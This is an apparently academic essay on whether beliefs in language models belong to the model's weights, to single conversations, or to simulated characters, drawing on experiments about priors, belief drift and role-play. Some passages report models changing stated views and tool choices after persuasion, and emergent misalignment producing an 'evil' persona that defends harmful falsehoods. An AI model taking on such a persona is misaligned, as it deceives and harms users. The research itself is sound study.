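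In a control experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own, so it wasn't simply copying the letter. When its answer was hidden, Gemma tended to give the same answer again if it had been confident in it, even though the transcript recorded neither the answer nor the confidence. So an answer can persist because the weights produce it again from the same question, or because the model can read that it already gave it, which is possible only within that conversation.

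Text can change a model's representations even if the model didn't write it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations that Gemma 3 27B had never had as though they were its own. Gemma's internal representations of which answers were factual changed much as they did in a real conversation. They changed far less when the context contained a science fiction story that was clearly fiction. This suggests that a text's effect depends both on its content and on whether it appears to record what the model has said. Whether the model actually wrote it seems to matter little, which fits the earlier point that an instance given a forged transcript is just as ready to answer "Thursday".

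Testing something that a model has settled on but hasn't written down would be more revealing. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers track which item the model seems to have in mind at each turn and count a change of item as an inconsistency, even if none of the answers conflict.

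Branching the transcript into several continuations could make this test stricter. The same text and weights produce practically the same activations, so a choice the model made before the first question should be present in every continuation. If the model names a different animal in each of five continuations, and all five fit the answers so far, it probably never chose one and was relying only on the constraints in the text.

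### A prior for the model and a posterior for the conversation

Bayesian statistics offers a more precise version of the divided proposal. A prior is a set of degrees of belief before some evidence comes in, and a posterior is the prior updated on that evidence. Perhaps the model has the prior, which it got from training, and each conversation has a posterior.

Suppose a model's prior about the chance that a certain coin lands heads is a Beta(2,2) distribution. This is the prior of someone who thinks the coin is probably roughly fair but wouldn't be astonished to learn otherwise. In general, after h heads and t tails, a Beta(a,b) prior becomes a Beta(a + h, b + t) posterior, and its mean is the number of heads divided by the total, counting a and b as if they were earlier heads and tails. If the user in one conversation reports 7 heads in 10 tosses, the conversation's estimate is:

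(2 + 7) / (4 + 10) = 9/14, or about 0.64

If a user in another conversation reports 3 heads in 10 tosses of the same coin, the estimate there is 5/14, or about 0.36. The two estimates differ only because the conversations contain different evidence, and the shared model's own estimate can be said to have stayed at 1/2.

This handles shared beliefs and local differences neatly, but it isn't quite the original proposal. A posterior can be a standing belief, since the estimate of 9/14 can persist while the user talks about something else. This account also gives us no reason to deny that the conversation holds the prior, since the conversation's own degree of belief is 1/2 before the user mentions any tosses. And 9/14 is a single degree of belief that depends on both the prior and the evidence, not a belief of the model's with a belief of the conversation's added to it.

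We can still test whether language models behave as this version predicts. If a model has a prior, it should report that prior in every conversation that supplies no evidence, and its answers across those conversations should follow the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) checks this with questions about future events, such as whether a film will score at least 95% on a review site. It tests three rules, one of which is that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Someone who breaks this rule by giving 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

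When Filbry and colleagues asked for each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in over half the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 1 of 30 scenarios. The researchers suggest that separate conversations lack "a persistent common representation", since the models can clearly apply the rules.

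That may be too strong. If a model's answers average 0.6 and 0.4 but vary by a percentage point or two, separate conversations might give 0.61 and 0.41, which add up to more than 1. Smolin and Wilder's predictions across conversations can succeed despite such errors, because they depend mostly on which cases get higher probabilities. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answer of 0.6 is also in its context, so it can give 0.4 to match, as a person could without having a real opinion. So the experiment doesn't refute a rough prior that all the conversations share, but it does suggest that precise, coherent probabilities form within a conversation.

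Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the best evidence for the Bayesian version. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain things, after showing it up to 128 similar questions with the answers of, for instance, a psychopath. They modelled its readiness to answer in the same way as a belief that this character is the right one for the context:

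log odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

Here b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples, and γ and α determine how much the examples count. For example, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds with no examples are −4, a probability of about 2%. With 16 examples they are −4 + 4 = 0, or 50%, and with 64 they are −4 + 8 = 4, or 98%. The model's behaviour therefore changes little at first and then quite suddenly. Across five sets of questions, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with results the researchers held back.

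In ideal Bayesian reasoning, 64 examples would count four times as much as 16, but in the formula they count only twice as much. There are also two difficulties in dividing beliefs between the weights and individual conversations. First, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many contexts, and it could describe those averages well even if the degree of belief didn't change so smoothly in any single conversation. Second, they could shift the curve by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Steering adds a constant to the formula, as a change in the prior would. If the constant were 2 in the example above, the probability would reach 50% after 4 examples instead of 16. Since steering doesn't change the weights, a quantity that behaves like a prior can depend on the activations in a single conversation, although without steering it presumably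 comes from training.

Researchers have also tested how well models update their degrees of belief within a conversation. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models' posteriors don't consistently match those implied by their own priors and judgments of the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes a task in which a model identifies an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. Models did badly without step-by-step reasoning, but modern ones came close to the exact answer when they used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also handle a version with no exact formula when allowed to write and run code. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* likewise reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently.

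These results support only the conversation's half of the Bayesian version. In the protein task, the prompt gives the prior, so success doesn't require the weights to contain one. A model's estimates can also move without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and found that their probabilities drifted in the early rounds, though a Bayesian wouldn't expect to learn anything from their own guesses. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

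### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

A posterior determines both the current estimate and how far new evidence will move it. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior in the earlier example was Beta(9,5), with a mean of 9/14, or about 0.64. A Beta(90,50) posterior has the same mean but represents ten times as much evidence. If the next ten tosses all come up tails, the first estimate falls to 9/24, or 0.375, and the second only to 90/150, or 0.6. So if a conversation really has a posterior, something in it should determine how far its estimate will move in response to new evidence.

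*Same Answer, Different Future* tested this by giving models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin. The researchers picked records and summaries that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In the fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In the sixth, it moved equally far after both.

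They also expressed the firmness of an estimate as a number of tosses. Suppose that after 16 new tosses, a change in the old proportion of heads affects the estimate three times as much as an equal change in the new proportion. The old evidence is then worth 3 × 16 = 48 tosses. An ideal reasoner would always count 64 tosses as 64. The results for three of the models show how much the actual values depended on the form of the evidence and on the question.

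| What 64 tosses were worth | Record, when asked about the next 100 tosses | Summary, when asked about the next 100 tosses | Record, when asked about the next toss | Summary, when asked about the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

This is a serious problem for the claim that these conversations have posteriors. Qwen3-32B treats the same summary as worth 128 tosses when the question is about the next hundred tosses, but 42 when it is about the next toss. No single Beta distribution fits both answers. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

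These results fit the view in *Same Answer, Different Future* that a model rereads its evidence each time it answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses. About a third of the record's influence on the estimate remained, although the model had attended to the earlier tosses while processing the last 16. They also steered two small models towards a particular estimate by changing the activations at a few positions, without changing the text to match. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. But Qwen3.8-27B, most of whose layers carry a running state instead of attending to every earlier token, kept the steered estimate about as firmly as one based on real tosses. How a model holds evidence from a conversation may therefore depend on its architecture.

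Step-by-step reasoning makes a large difference. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they treated 64 tosses as worth between 58 and 67, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary. Among recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as worth about 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the record. A conversation can therefore behave as if it had a proper posterior. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read do this by writing the counts into the context, and their final answers follow those counts even when they are wrong.

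### Beliefs that change as a conversation grows

Most conversations contain arguments, stories and opinions rather than simple evidence like coin tosses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again in the same context. In some trials, a model spent ten rounds discussing a moral dilemma or a risky request with a second model, which either debated the first or tried to persuade it. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or did its own research on them, and then answered 51 political questions.

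| Stated views that shifted | After debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4, which the researchers tested only on the political questions, shifted most after reading, at 27.2%. These figures don't measure how easily a model would give up its belief about Paris. For the moral and safety topics, the researchers chose questions on which models often disagree, and the political questions are controversial too. All the models are from 2025. None of these shifts changed any weights, so if GPT-5 changed its mind in a debate, only that instance changed, and a new conversation would start from the original views.

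Geng and colleagues also checked whether the models' actions changed, for example by having them choose between tools that implied different positions. After debate, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices shifted in 40.0%, more often than its stated views. The researchers think the two kinds of shift are related, but the totals can't establish that or confirm that the models' beliefs changed. GPT-5's stated views shifted in 54.7% of cases, so in principle its stated views and its choices could have shifted in entirely different cases. Smolin and Wilder's method would be a better test because it predicts a decision in a case from reports about that same case.

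The political shifts are also hard to explain as responses to specific evidence. For a few conservative texts that had moved Grok 4 on 90% of a small set of questions, the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question. Even with 200 sentences missing, Grok 4 still shifted on 90% of the questions. The general character of the text seems to have mattered more than any argument about a topic such as gun control. A Bayesian model could treat the text as evidence about what kind of conversation this is, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, but believing that the conversation calls for conservative answers is different from believing that those answers are right.

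Some beliefs are much more stable. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which an assistant makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about those claims fell from 77.8% to zero. On general science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, it fell only from 99% to 95%. This roughly fits the divided proposal, because many beliefs seem to survive even a very odd conversation. An instruction can still override them. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the transcript included a couple of reversed answers, accuracy on the science questions dropped to 11.8%.

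The researchers also found a direction in the model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. They chose it so that it would still work on opposite day, when the model says the reverse of what is true. During the conversation, the answers about chakras swapped sides along this direction, while the general science answers mostly stayed where they were. So the conversation changed the model's internal representations as well as its output.

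A change in a model's representations during a conversation may not be a change of belief. When Gemma processed a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, its representations of the relevant answers flipped back and forth depending on whose turn it was. If these representations encoded what the instance believed, it would have changed its mind with every turn. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model was playing each role in turn.

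## Characters as a third kind of bearer

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) pairs the prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther." with questions such as "Is the Earth a round globe, not a flat plane?" A model that plays along will answer no, and may add that the horizon always looks level and that photographs from space are fake. Does anything in such a conversation believe that the Earth is flat?

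Suppose a user asks a language model to play a flat-earther. The model as a whole can hardly be what believes the Earth is flat, since it may be helping a navigator plot a course round the globe at the same moment. The instance in this conversation is a better candidate, but it might drop the act as soon as the user asked. We could instead attribute the belief to the character, the flat-earther. Or perhaps nothing has the belief, just as no actor in a play needs to believe the lines.

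Characters like this don't fit on either side of the divided proposal. The model learned during training how flat-earthers argue, so the character's profile depends on the weights and can recur in any conversation, as "Paris" can. But the character gives answers only in conversations where something has evoked it, and there it can also take on facts specific to the conversation, such as "Thursday".

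We also can't treat the profile in the weights as a standing belief that the Earth is flat, because we would then have to say the model holds that belief even while it helps the navigator. The profile is better described as knowledge about flat-earthers, which a novelist might also have. At most it is a disposition to believe, and only if playing a flat-earther is a way of coming to believe what flat-earthers believe.

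### Authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of the view that a language model represents other people's beliefs without having a single set of its own. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten propositions each, with one fictional author per article. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained a small network on the articles without labelling their authors.

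Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believes everything. Given the network's internal state halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify with 98% accuracy which kind of author the network was imitating. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

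Andreas concludes that if the people who wrote the training text disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. Beliefs exist only for the "individual agents being modeled in context". In our example, the model represents a flat-earther in one conversation and someone who knows that the Earth is round in the navigator's.

This argument works best for disputed propositions. If "cats are mammals" belongs to both A and B, every author believes it, and the experiment gives us no reason to deny that the model believes it too. Flat-earthers and their critics, for example, agree about the capital of France. Andreas was also describing models that start without committing to any particular beliefs and take on an author's as the text goes on, but developers now give their models a default character.

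### The Assistant as a default character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this default arises. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and because so much text is by or about people, it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, the developer reinforces some replies over others, which refines one character, the Assistant. Each reinforced reply is evidence of what the Assistant is like. In one experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states. The paper's explanation is that someone who uses such names probably lives in the 19th century, so the model simulated an Assistant from that period, with the beliefs of the time.

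Marks and colleagues readily attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing them to the model that simulates it. Their comparison of the model to a novelist makes this wariness hard to maintain. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may have made the same mistake. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an AI assistant miscounts the r's in "strawberry", the underlying model doesn't know the answer either. But if there are things the model doesn't know, there are presumably things it does know, and the obvious explanation of the flat-earth conversation is that the model knows better than the character it simulates.

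A defender could reply that a model "knows" something only in the sense that the information is available to its characters, as a library's books are available to readers. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, or something more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond simulating it accurately. The defender's reply fits only if the model is like an operating system.

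### Whether a character can have a mind

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a character can be a real believer. They start with a character who has no mind of her own, a Ruthless Queen whom Roberta plays in the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons. Another player, Callum, predicts the Queen's moves by attributing beliefs and desires to her. But we can predict the game equally well from the players' minds alone, because Roberta has beliefs about what the Queen would do. This account requires two minds instead of four, and it also covers what happens when Roberta does something wildly out of character and Callum stops the game to object.

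They think a chatbot's character is different because no one like Roberta is behind it. Several instances, and even several models, may help produce one character. They also see little sign that a model has a coherent psychology apart from the characters it simulates.

The character also doesn't exist only in the user's imagination, as Wilson's personality does for Chuck, the castaway who befriends a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each predicted what Wilson would do next, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could correct them. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out. Having ruled out both the player and the user's imagination, Keeling and Street conclude that the best explanation of the conversation includes the character's own mental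 states.

On this view, the character has both kinds of belief, but only within a conversation. The weights may contain a detailed profile of the character, but until a conversation produces it, the character is a "merely potential" mind and so has no standing beliefs. Once it exists, it can learn something early in the conversation and use it later, even if a different model has taken over. The character is, on this view, like the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

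The flat-earther probably fails Keeling and Street's test. They accept that a bare prompt such as "You are a pirate" may not create a character with a mind, because the instruction itself predicts the pirate talk well enough. A richer flat-earther would still have something like a Roberta playing it. Suppose the user breaks off to ask for help with a real journey, and the assistant drops the role and plans a route on a globe. We can predict its answers before and after the interruption if we say that the Assistant was playing a flat-earther, but we can't predict the change if we attribute the beliefs to the flat-earther. So the flat-earther seems to be in the Queen's position, even if the Assistant isn't.

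### Personas as bearers

Beckmann and Butlin would also deny that the flat-earther is a separate mind, because they distinguish roles from personas, which are stable profiles that a model settles into across unrelated contexts. A model can play Charles Darwin, but they don't think it has a Darwin persona. They are most confident that the Assistant is a persona. There is also evidence for an "evil" persona, which can appear in emergent misalignment, when a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. A third candidate is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have drawn out of a chatbot.

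On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On their model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a persona's behaviour wherever it appears, so a user who loses her account and later gets Aura to reappear in the same model is talking to the same Aura as before.

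| | What has standing beliefs | What has occurrent beliefs | Does anything believe that the Earth is flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas | An author represented in a context | The same author | The author that the model represents |
| Marks and colleagues | The Assistant or another simulated character | The same character | The flat-earther, as a character in a story might |
| Keeling and Street | A character, once a conversation brings it about | The same character | Probably not, if the role is thin or the Assistant is playing it |
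| Instance-persona view | A persona within one conversation | The same persona | Probably not, because the flat-earther is only a role |
| Model-persona view | A persona across conversations | The same persona, in whichever conversations it is active | Probably not, for the same reason |

None of these views gives standing beliefs to one bearer and occurrent beliefs to another. The model-persona view comes closest to the first half of the divided proposal, since a single Assistant would have the belief about Paris in every conversation. But that Assistant would also make all the judgments, including both the judgment that the meeting is on Thursday and the judgment that it is on Tuesday. Beckmann and Butlin note that if developers trained away every other persona, the view would amount to one mind per model.

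The instance-persona view avoids that contradiction but has trouble with memory. Suppose conversation A drifts from the Assistant to Aura after the user has mentioned Thursday. Attention gives Aura access to the message, so on this view Aura starts out with information that another mind learned. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. He kept his memories, and we normally think he was the same person afterwards. They consider the shared memory a real disadvantage of the view. The belief about Paris raises a similar problem, because it would pass from one bearer to another even if nothing changed in how the model produces "Paris".

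### What changes inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for characters in the activations of three models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over up to 1,200 answers per role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages. The main direction ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants. The researchers found almost the same directions in a version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training. This supports the idea that models first learn the range of characters and developers then pick one out.

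A shift along the main direction can change what a model claims about itself. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers shifted its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was from São Paulo. But in ordinary replies by the Assistant, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The researchers think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. So a model could change character without changing what it represents about France.

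These characters also depend on the conversation moment by moment. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position on the main direction fairly well from the user's latest message. Beckmann and Butlin found that earlier replies matter too. In a conversation where Qwen had become Aura, they edited the stored keys and values for the model's past replies without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model.

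In another test, Qwen's position while it was processing the user's messages hardly depended on which character was giving the replies. If personas have beliefs, those beliefs may therefore be standing beliefs for much of a conversation, available but not in use until the persona's next turn.

Preferences seem to follow the character more closely. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that predicted which tasks the model preferred when choosing between pairs from a pool of 6,000. With the default Assistant, harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower on this direction than harmless replies on the same topic, but with an evil persona they scored 1.15 points higher. A program that represented only the content of the conversation still scored the harmful replies lower. Adding the direction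 to one task and subtracting it from the other could move the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

The direction that Gilg and colleagues found with the Assistant also steered the choices of the other characters they tested, so characters with opposite preferences can share one vehicle. But in Qwen 3.5 122B, this sharing failed almost completely between the Assistant and a sadist that researchers had created by further training. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of a hidden agent whose preferences stay the same under every character, which is some evidence against the picture of an alien playing the Assistant.

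An interpretivist who wants each believer to have its own desires might take this as support for personas. But desires can change without beliefs changing, as with the villain who plans to rob the Louvre. An instance could also have different desires at different times, as people do.

The results on truth are harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversal in how Gemma 3 represented claims about chakras was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter version, weaker in the 12-billion one and barely present in the 4-billion one, so it isn't simply a weakness of small models. Their role-play explanation draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They note that they read the activations after the model had received an answer, so they couldn't check whether these representations cause it to answer as it does.

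### Pretence or belief

An actor playing a flat-earther can say everything a real one would, but she still believes that the Earth is round, and that belief guides what she does offstage. To tell whether a model is pretending, we should look for a belief that contradicts what it says and still has effects.

Consistency within the role doesn't show whether a belief is real or pretended, because a good actor also works out what follows from the part. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes an exchange in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 stated that the Earth is flat once the user had made it a matter of personal trust. The exchange includes the inference that horizons on a flat Earth would be boundaries, which fits either belief or pretence. But the paper also explains that navigation, time zones and astronomy all presuppose that the Earth is round, so anyone who really gave up that belief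 would have to revise many others.

A more revealing test would give the model a reason to step outside the performance. Suppose the user of our flat-earther asks whether a plane with a range of 15,000 km can get her from Sydney to Santiago without refuelling, and says she is about to charter one. The distance is about 11,300 km on the globe, but about 25,700 km on the map that many flat-earthers favour, a disc with the North Pole at the centre. If the model answers that the plane will make it, it is relying on a round Earth, whatever its earlier answers about the horizon. If it answers that she will run out of fuel, we have some reason to think that the flat Earth is more than a performance.

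Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran similar tests with historical characters such as Darwin. They used false claims that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured how far each claim moved on a scale based on the model's activations, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones. They also had the model assert the claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

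For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment on other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. The results for Llama 3.3 70B depended heavily on the method used to produce the character.

| | Move towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on a character's outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
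| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models with the lightest training gave their character's name, birthplace and similar details about 98% of the time, but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. They stood by true claims 65% of the time, so politeness alone doesn't explain the retractions. They often took back a claim while still talking like the character. A skilled actor would have defended the aether, so the models were pretending rather badly, and these lapses are good evidence that they represented the claims as false all along. Prompts alone also left the models' representations of truth almost unchanged.

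Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes than Sturgeon and colleagues did, more likely because of the subject and the build-up than because of where the statements were placed. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they put each statement in the user's message, where the character might not be active, or in the model's own reply. A long conversation in which the model's own replies seem to have led it to accept a claim may produce larger changes than an instruction to play a character, and claims about chakras may be easier to shift than claims about basic science. The shape of the Earth is basic science, so a one-line prompt probably makes the model talk like a flat-earther without giving it a belief-like state, even within that conversation, that the Earth is flat.

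These measurements can mislead, however. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may partly measure how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. A measure of truth fitted to the Assistant might therefore be inaccurate for another character, so it helps that the behavioural tests support the same conclusion.

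If the flat-earther is a pretence, something must be doing the pretending. It must keep track of the role while still believing that the Earth is round, so that it can use that belief when the user asks about her flight. The instance can do both, and so can the Assistant persona if we count it as still present during the role-play. The flat-earther can't, because it is the character being played.

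Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of belief. The affected Llama model stood by harmful falsehoods 56% of the time and by ordinary truths only 35% of the time. But only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were clearly misaligned, so even here the evil persona doesn't seem to be active in every conversation. A defender of the model-persona view could say that this persona has its own standing beliefs, which show only when it is active.

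The Assistant might itself be a pretence too. According to *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers argued in a debate on Twitter that Claude doesn't role-play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, asked what Claude is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his birth year as 1917. Claude predicts Kennedy's next words in much the same way as it predicts the Assistant's, yet it sounds odd to say that Claude realizes Kennedy.

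Testing for a contrary belief may separate the two cases without relying on a difference in how the model produces the words. If we interrupt Kennedy to ask what is really answering, a current model will normally identify itself as an AI. But when the Assistant tells the navigator that the Earth is round, we see no sign of a contrary belief behind the answer.

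## Moving a belief between the context and the weights

In the examples so far, the model has drawn "Paris" from its weights and "Thursday" from the context. Engineers can also put a meeting's date into the weights, and the divided proposal implies that this can give the belief a new bearer. That implication is hard to accept if every conversation behaves the same as before. Researchers have tested how closely the behavior matches.

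### Four ways to supply the date

The user in A can type that the meeting is on Thursday, which puts the date in the model's context. But knowledge of this kind disappears before the next conversation, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains.

The service can instead keep a file of notes about the user and add it to the context whenever she starts a new conversation. Some products already have a memory feature. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that the programming assistant Claude Code takes notes on their preferences.

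A third way is to train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for this user alone. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the formula for the leading method, low-rank adaptation:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, γ is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter adds only 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) considers an assistant that updates a user's adapter after she corrects an answer. One server can process her conversation together with other people's even though their adapters differ.

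Finally, the company can train the date into the weights that everyone uses. The assistant in B would have "Thursday" available before its user typed "Tuesday", but an assistant at another firm would have it too, even though that firm's budget meeting is on a different day. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty in learning from users, because a system has to work out both what each lesson is and where it applies.

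| Where the date is | Which conversations can use it | What has the standing belief, on the divided proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A | Nothing on the original version, conversation A on the amended one |
| A memory file | This user's conversations | The same as for a prompt, once a conversation has read the file |
| An adapter | This user's conversations | Unclear |
| The shared weights | All conversations | The model |

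The adapter is a difficult case because it consists of weights that not all conversations share. If a model is the function that its weights define, the adapter gives this user a model of her own. Her model and the one used in B would then each have a belief about Paris, although the link between France and Paris is in the weights they share. Alternatively, the original weights could be the model, and the belief about Thursday could belong to something between the model and a single conversation. We might then need further bearers of belief for teams and companies. The startup Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

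The rival view gives the same answer in all four cases. Whatever route the date takes, the instance that uses it has the belief.

### Otto's notebook

A memory file resembles the notebook in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the museum's address. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook. If he believed only that the notebook contained the address, we would have to mention the notebook in every explanation of what he does, which they call "one step too many". They compare him with Inga, who remembers the address unaided. We don't explain her walk to the museum by her beliefs about her memory.

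They also imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain are just like Otto's but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. The two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ. Suppose the users in A and B both have memory files, one containing "Thursday" and the other "Tuesday". The weights are identical, like the twins' brains, but by the same reasoning the beliefs differ. By this argument, something smaller than the model has standing beliefs, which the original proposal doesn't allow.

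The comparison with Otto depends on how the assistant uses its file. Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. A file that the service loads into every conversation meets at least the first two conditions. In some systems, the model has to start a search to read its notes, and it may answer a question about the date with "I don't know" without searching first. Clark and Chalmers think that the contents of a Filofax count less clearly as beliefs if its owner similarly fails to check it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies their conditions to AI agents and concludes that faster storage can make notes easy to reach, but automatic acceptance depends on how engineers connect the notes to the model.

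Otto also consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this. Whether an assistant meets this condition depends on what we take Otto's counterpart to be. Suppose the instance in conversation A writes the note, and the user later opens a new conversation, C. If the counterpart is a single instance, the one in C has never accepted the note before, so it is more like a new secretary reading a predecessor's diary. If the counterpart lasts from A to C, it is more like Otto. Chalmers ties the user's conversation partner to a thread of memory based on a conversation, and a file that both conversations use might be a reason to treat them as one thread.

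On Tuesday night, though, no instance is using the file, whereas Otto still exists when his notebook is in his pocket. The belief might even belong to the user. Clark and Chalmers allow that a waiter could store some of a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, if she relies on him enough. Similarly, a user who relies on an assistant to keep track of all her appointments might believe that the meeting is on Thursday because that date is in the file.

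Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that the example makes Inga's memory too much like a notebook, and suggests treating remembering as something people do. The objection fits language models because the weights contain no sentence about Paris for the model to look up, and a line in a file has no effect until the model processes it. This is a reason not to identify a belief with an item stored in either place.

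### Training a prompt into the weights

To compare the context and the weights fairly, we need a fact that reaches the same conversations through both. Suppose a company begins every conversation with an instruction that includes "The budget meeting is on Thursday." It then trains this sentence into the shared weights and deletes the instruction. If the training works perfectly, no user can tell the difference. But according to the amended version of the divided proposal, each conversation used to have its own belief about the meeting, and now the model has that belief instead.

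A defender could reply that the number of conversations that share a belief determines whether the model or the conversation has it, so the model already had the belief while the date was in the instruction. But the argument for the proposal started from the difference between weights and activations, and this reply abandons that difference. It also makes the bearer of a belief in one conversation depend on other conversations. If the company removed the instruction from every conversation except A, the belief in A would then belong to the conversation instead of the model, although nothing in A had changed.

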